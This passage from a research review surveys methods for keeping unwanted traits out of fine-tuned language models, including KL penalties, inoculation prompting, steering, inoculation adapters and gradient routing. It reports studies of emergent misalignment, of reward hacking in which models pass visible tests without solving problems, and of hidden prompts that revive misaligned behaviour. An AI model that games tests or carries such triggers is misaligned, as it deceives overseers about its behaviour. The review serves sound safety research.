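These models are narrow in a different way from Soligo and colleagues' medical model. They behave badly on fewer prompts, but their bad behavior on those prompts is as broad as before. If a model answers a question about boredom with harmful suggestions, its bad behavior isn't limited to poisonous recipes. The general questions Kaczér and colleagues used might not detect this kind of misalignment, so the results in the table don't establish that the selected data confined the bad behavior to the trained subject.

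Clarke and colleagues' regression suggests why this happens. When harmless data lacks some feature of the bad examples, that feature becomes a better predictor of bad behavior, so the model learns to misbehave when the feature is present. That feature may not be the one the developer had in mind. Rao and colleagues found that answer length could distort the apparent effect of harmless data, so developers should match the harmless and bad examples in length and format as well as subject.

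### The price of a narrow change

The narrow medical model gives bad medical advice without being generally misaligned. It shows that the two are linked because training favors the broad change, and that developers can prevent this by penalizing that change. Without such a penalty, training moves the model away from the narrow behavior. The butterflies' eyespots are different, because ten generations of selection never produced the wanted color combination.

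When a developer uses a penalty to counter a model's tendency to learn the broad change, how well the model still learns the narrow one depends on which examples the penalty covers. Soligo and colleagues penalized changes on other subjects, and their model still learned the medical task. Kaczér and colleagues applied a KL penalty to the bad examples themselves, so it opposed the change they were training. It sharply reduced general misalignment but also nearly halved bad answers in the trained subject.

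The same penalty stopped a model from learning a harmless but unusual task, which was simplifying algebra in which the operation symbols had swapped meanings. The model got at most 1% of these problems right with the penalty, compared with 30–38% without it. But the penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, so the penalty may be a serious problem only when a task contradicts what the model already knows.

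Developers can also apply training pressure to the model's internal features. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified a small set of features that control misalignment and trained the model in a way that discouraged strengthening them. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six subjects without making the model worse overall.

Each of these methods requires the developer to decide in advance what should stay the same. Soligo and colleagues needed matching examples from other subjects, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu needed to know which features to block. A developer training against sycophancy could use a KL penalty to hold the model's stated confidence steady on ordinary questions, but would first need examples where that confidence is worth preserving. The penalty would also preserve any overconfidence in the original model.

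## Which training methods keep traits apart, and does the separation last?

A developer can sometimes stop a model from learning an unwanted trait by asking for that trait during training. This method, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removes it after training. It doesn't need a KL penalty or extra examples. It often works, but the trait can come back when a prompt resembles the removed instruction. Other methods supply the trait through the model's activations or through added weights, and the trait seems less likely to return with added weights.

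### Learning capitals without Spanish

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote every answer in a set of school math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers learns both habits and uses them on other subjects too. The researchers wanted a model that wrote in capitals but still answered in English, although none of the training answers were in English.

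One run added an instruction to speak Spanish to every training example, and another added an instruction to use capitals. The models were then tested without these instructions. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B used only one of the two habits, Spanish or capitals, under two neutral test instructions.

| Added during training | English in capitals, "helpful assistant" | Spanish without capitals, "helpful assistant" | English in capitals, "be concise" added | Spanish without capitals, "be concise" added |
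|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Request for Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Request for capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The first row is low because that model mostly answered in Spanish and in capitals at once. Asking for capitals during training kept them out of the model's later answers almost perfectly. Asking for Spanish worked less reliably, and only 35% of the answers were in English capitals under the plainer test instruction. GPT-4.1 almost never answered in Spanish after the same training, but it also learned to use capitals less well, and the researchers don't know why.

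The method also works when the two traits appear in different examples. After training on a dataset with half the answers in Spanish and half in French, GPT-4.1 used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the instruction to only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

### One sentence against emergent misalignment

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example. When that sentence was left out at test time, the model still wrote insecure code but rarely gave misaligned answers to general questions. Soligo and colleagues had needed a penalty to get a similarly narrow result. Tan and colleagues' sentence had the same effect with two other datasets, one of which expressed only unpopular tastes in art and music.

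In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects with instructions that asked only for the narrow habit, such as "You give reckless financial advice". Inoculation lowered the rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 76% to 29% after training on harmful financial advice, from 60% to 29% for medical advice and from 34% to 11% for extreme sports. The original models' rates were 3% to 7%. These rates count only coherent answers, which made up a third to a half of all answers in the financial tests.

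### Why would asking for a trait prevent it?

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model. A simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose the model chooses between Spanish and English, and gives Spanish a probability $p$. When the training answer is in Spanish, the loss is $-\ln p$, and a training step pushes up the model's internal score for Spanish in proportion to

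$$1 - p$$

If the instruction raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.95, for example, the push falls from 0.98 to 0.05. The push toward capitals doesn't change, because the instruction doesn't mention capitals.

If this explanation is right, any instruction that makes the model expect the trait should work. To test this, the researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob" and to use capitals when told "You are Alice". "You are Bob" then worked about as well against Spanish as an explicit request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals. In a similar experiment with German, "You are Alice" worked only if the model had first learned that Alice speaks German.

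A second team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), developed the method at about the same time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they measured before training how strongly different instructions brought out an unwanted behavior. In four tests, the instructions that brought it out more strongly generally gave better protection against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

A fifth test fits this explanation less well. The researchers trained Qwen2-7B on *reward hacking*, here meaning code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Adding their instructions during training reduced cheating afterward, even though none of the instructions had made the original model cheat. The cheating must therefore have been almost as surprising with the instruction as without it, at least when training began.

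Another possibility is that the model learns to show the trait only when it sees the instruction. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, note that a fixed instruction can make any trait depend on it, including one the developer wants. Both explanations may be partly right. If the model barely learned the trait, no prompt should easily bring it back, but wording similar to the instruction might do so if the model learned the trait as a response to it.

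### Reward hacking at Anthropic

The most realistic test of inoculation comes from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which used the kind of reinforcement learning Anthropic uses to train Claude. According to Dubiński and colleagues, models that learned to exploit their rewards also became broadly misaligned. The misalignment appeared in chat-style questions and in *agentic* tests, where a model carries out tasks, including realistic coding sessions.

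Ordinary preference training on chat removed the misalignment in the chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have missed this remaining misalignment.

Inoculation, which involves telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, worked better. It reduced the broader misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still learned to hack. Anthropic has since begun using the method to train Claude.

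The timing of the instruction seems to matter. In the successful version, the instruction was present both when the model wrote its answers and when it trained on them. When MacDiarmid and colleagues added the instruction only after the answers were written and then fine-tuned on them, it did not prevent misalignment, especially in the agentic tests.

### Inoculating against sycophancy

Wichers and colleagues studied sycophancy by training a small model, Gemma 2B, on problems about common divisors. In every training example, the user proposed a correct solution, and the answer praised the user, confirmed the solution and worked through the problem. Because the user was always right, the model also learned to confirm wrong solutions.

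Most instructions that told the model the user was correct reduced this sycophancy both on the trained problems and on other tasks. They usually lowered accuracy slightly on the trained problems. The wording mattered a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

Instructions to praise the user made the trained model praise users less, but most of them left its agreement with wrong solutions unchanged or increased it. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that steering can change praise and agreement separately. These results suggest that training can too, though they come from one small model and one narrow dataset.

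### Losing a trait the developer wanted

Inoculation can also suppress a good trait. Dymkiewicz and colleagues cite an experiment by Wichers and colleagues in which a model inoculated against playfulness also learned less empathy. One possible reason, based on the arithmetic above, is that a request for playful answers also makes empathetic ones more likely, which would reduce the push to learn both.

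Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained models on six pairs of traits, one wanted and one unwanted. In each dataset, 95% of the examples showed both traits and 5% showed only the wanted one. The team then developed *stratified inoculation*, in which examples that show both traits keep the instruction that asks for the unwanted one. Examples that show only the wanted trait make up a quarter of the training instead of 5%, and they come with varied instructions that don't ask for the unwanted trait and in some cases forbid it.

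The table gives average scores on a scale of 0 to 100, with the wanted trait first and the unwanted trait second. The last column shows models trained once on only the clean examples, with about 250 clean examples in each case.

| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Ordinary training | Inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces itself / sycophancy | 100 / 69 | 94 / 47 | 95 / 23 | 94 / 22 |
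| French / capitals | 32 / 83 | 53 / 12 | 71 / 5 | 64 / 3 |
| States its confidence / poetic style | 83 / 67 | 68 / 16 | 81 / 11 | 72 / 19 |
| Gives historical context / dangerous sports advice | 84 / 82 | 77 / 58 | 83 / 23 | 40 / 36 |
| Uses technical terms / harmful financial advice | 90 / 90 | 88 / 77 | 80 / 17 | 34 / 13 |
| Gives conditional advice / dangerous medical advice | 85 / 95 | 83 / 73 | 90 / 23 | 68 / 37 |

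Ordinary inoculation lowered stated confidence by 15 points. Stratified inoculation recovered most of that loss and reduced every unwanted trait further, but technical language was eight points lower than with ordinary inoculation.

In the sycophancy experiment, training on only the clean 5% of the data worked about as well as training on all of it, which makes the result less impressive. The wanted trait there, the model introducing itself, is easy to learn. When the wanted trait was harder to learn, as with technical terms or historical context, the clean examples weren't enough, and the mixed examples taught the model much more.

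Stratified inoculation probably works for the same reason as Clarke and colleagues' extra number lists. When every example carries the same instruction, the data don't show which behavior depends on it. Clean examples with other instructions show that the wanted trait should appear even without that instruction. Repeating the clean examples helped by itself, but varying their instructions improved both scores further.

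When the researchers put examples of the unwanted trait in the clean group, the trait appeared more often under ordinary prompts. Leaving clean examples in the inoculated group did little harm, so a developer who is unsure whether an example is clean should inoculate it.

### When the unwanted trait comes back

The usual tests leave out the inoculation instruction, so they can miss behavior that depends on it. Tan and colleagues found that their insecure-code model, which had seemed well behaved, gave some misaligned answers when told "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues, who call this *conditional misalignment*, found that harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could also trigger it. The share of misaligned answers varied by instruction and reached 31%. Harmless instructions did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained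 on secure code.

An instruction can bring back a trait that it forbids. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on ordinary examples plus 90 questions that asked for an unusual answer format and had answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. When a later question asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time when the instruction was absent, but the rate was close to 100% when it was present. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the name back in a substantial share of answers.

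A second inoculation instruction worked better. It suppressed the name in every run, and only very similar wording restored it. A developer can't easily predict which prompts will bring a trait back, because that depends on the instruction and varies between training runs.

These results also complicate Betley and colleagues' finding that training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when users had asked for the code, for instance to teach a class. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same examples and mentioned a class in the test questions, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o the rate was 0.3%, so the original conclusion mostly holds for that model.

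Later training on good examples can also leave some misalignment behind. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code, the researchers trained it on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. It then gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. When a prompt asked for a coding format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, a small share but about ten times the rate without the coding prompt.

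Inoculation may be more reliable in Anthropic's training because the model learns from its own answers and the training includes written reasoning. Training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong trivia answers instead of another model's answers lowered its misalignment rate under the original instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%, but the same change didn't help Qwen3-32B much. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 18.4% after training on answers written without reasoning and 3.1% after training on answers that included it. When the researchers deleted the reasoning from those answers, the rate was 6.3%, so the reasoning text explains only part of the improvement.

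MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the training instruction, so the 75–90% reduction in misalignment might not hold when that instruction, or something like it, is present.

### Supplying the trait inside the model

Inoculation prompting requires a prompt that brings out the unwanted trait, which is hard to find if the model refuses to show the trait or isn't yet able to. Researchers can instead supply the trait directly.

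*Preventative steering* adds a steering direction for the unwanted trait while the model trains and removes it afterward. The direction can be a persona vector for that trait. As with inoculation, the reasoning is that if the added direction already makes the answers sycophantic, the weights don't have to change much to produce sycophancy.

*Concept ablation fine-tuning* blocks the model from using the unwanted concept during training. In the simplest case, one direction represents the concept, and the method removes each activation's component along it. This also removes the gradient's component along that direction, so training has to fit the examples in some other way. The method should work well if the chosen directions capture the whole concept and nothing else. If they miss part of the concept, the model can still use that part.

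Riché and colleagues' *inoculation adapters* put the unwanted trait into a separate set of weights. The method has three steps:

1. Train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on examples that show both traits.
3. Throw away the first adapter and keep the second.

Training puts little pressure on the second adapter to learn the unwanted trait because the first already provides it. In a *gated* version, the model also learns when and how strongly to apply the first adapter. A *complementary-gated* version adjusts both adapters, reducing one's effect as it increases the other's.

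### Which method gives the best trade-off?

Riché and colleagues compared these methods in nine experiments with models from several families. In one experiment, the wanted trait was speaking French and the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment from training on dangerous sports advice. The table shows the average pattern.

| Method | Wanted trait kept | Unwanted trait avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | More than with a plain adapter | Less well than with a plain adapter |
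| Preventative steering | More than with a plain adapter | Less well than with a gated adapter |
| Plain inoculation adapter | Less than with prompting or preventative steering | Very well |
| Gated adapter | About as much as with preventative steering | Better than with preventative steering |
| Complementary-gated adapter | About as much as with ordinary training | About as well as with preventative steering |

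No method was best on both measures. Concept ablation and the KL penalty gave worse trade-offs on average than the other methods, and the KL penalty did worst. This is consistent with the KL penalty's success in Soligo and colleagues' experiment, because that experiment aimed to confine a bad habit to medicine. Here the model was supposed to use its new habit everywhere, so a penalty on changing its general answers limits its use of French as well as its misalignment.

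Results differ greatly between experiments and the averages have wide margins of error, so the adapters' advantage over the best older methods is uncertain. The researchers chose the best version of inoculation prompting, preventative steering and the KL penalty after seeing the results, which should have favored those methods.

The adapters' clearest advantage was with traits that an instruction couldn't bring out. In one experiment, the model trained on French text written in a letter-shifting code and never saw an ordinary French word. With an inoculation adapter, it learned to speak French without reliably learning the code, while inoculation prompting didn't stop it from learning the code. In another experiment, the unwanted trait was sycophancy, and the model was a pretrained Gemma that didn't follow instructions reliably. Only the three kinds of adapter reduced sycophancy, and only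 partly.

The adapter's effect depends on what it was trained on. A frozen adapter with random weights had almost no effect. One trained on an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and unwanted traits, perhaps because the model learned to show them only when that adapter was present. The adapter's training examples can come from a different subject, however, so a developer could train one sycophancy adapter and reuse it.

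Inoculation adapters also left fewer hidden triggers than inoculation prompting. Riché and colleagues tested instructions that negated the inoculation instruction, copied its structure or shared its key words. In three experiments, these often brought the unwanted trait back after inoculation prompting but never after training with a plain inoculation adapter. The gated version had a few weak triggers and the complementary-gated version had some clear ones, so the unwanted trait was easier to bring back in the versions that kept more of the wanted trait.

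An AI auditor then searched for triggers in two of these experiments, holding 20 conversations with each model. It found no prompts that made the plain or gated models significantly more misaligned than the original model. This is encouraging, but the search could have missed a rare trigger.

### Choosing which weights learn what

The evolved modules described earlier took thousands of generations to form. In a neural network, a developer can create one deliberately by controlling which weights each training example changes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed this before the inoculation methods appeared. In simplified form, training example $i$ changes the weights in part $k$ of the network by

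$$\Delta\theta_k = -\eta\, m_{ik}\, g_{ik}$$

where $g_{ik}$ is the usual gradient and $\eta$ the step size. The developer sets $m_{ik}$ to 1 if that part should learn from the example and 0 if it shouldn't.

Their simplest experiment used a small network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then rebuilds it. Pictures of 0–4 could train only the first 16 numbers, and pictures of 5–9 only the last 16. A second network was then trained to rebuild the pictures from the last 16 numbers alone. It could rebuild 5–9, but its output for 0–4 was nearly the same whatever the picture showed. The digits don't separate like this without the restriction, since a network trained on one group can normally rebuild the other quite well.

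Routing a few examples in a language model can also affect related ones, an effect the researchers call *absorption*. They trained a model so that the word "California" could affect only one of the numbers in each activation across a range of layers. Unrouted words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number.

Absorption helps when nobody can label every bad example. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on children's stories, routed words from stories about forests and trees to extra neurons, and then deleted those neurons. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, this removed the model's ability to handle such stories more effectively than leaving the labeled ones out of training did.

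The same effect could be a problem when removing sycophancy. A developer might route examples of agreement with false claims to a set of neurons and delete those neurons later. But Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the early layers of one model represented agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones almost identically. If the routed neurons learned both, deleting them would also make the model worse at agreeing with users who are right.

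Gradient routing and inoculation adapters both put the unwanted trait in a part that the developer can remove. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, routing had to begin when the network was first trained, whereas an adapter works with a finished model. Their experiments were also much smaller and tested different things, so they don't show how routing compares with the other methods.

### What would a lasting separation look like?

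A model that passes the standard test might never have learned the unwanted trait, or it might show the trait only on prompts that the test leaves out. To tell these apart, a developer should test the model on prompts that resemble the training examples, on instructions that forbid the trait, and on realistic tasks as well as chat. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know what was in the training data is unlikely to guess which prompts trigger the trait. Another useful check is to scale up the changes that training made to the model, as Soligo and colleagues did.

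The separation should also survive further training, but in Soligo and colleagues' narrow medical model it was lost when training continued without the penalty. Similarly, Cloud and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning can often restore knowledge that has been removed from a finished model. A fair test would give the same further training to a model with the traits separated and a model that had never seen the unwanted trait. If the separated model picked up the trait faster, some of it had probably remained.

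Plain inoculation adapters did best on the first kind of test, with varied prompts. But the main comparisons in both Riché et al. and Dymkiewicz et al. measure models right after fine-tuning, so they don't show what another round of training would do.

Both teams also chose pairs of traits that are easy to tell apart, such as French and capital letters. They paired sycophancy with capital letters or with the model's habit of introducing itself, but never with overconfidence, hallucination or deception. An instruction or adapter for sycophancy might also increase confident errors, just as the request for playfulness may have increased empathy. That could suppress both faults, which a developer might welcome, but it wouldn't separate them.
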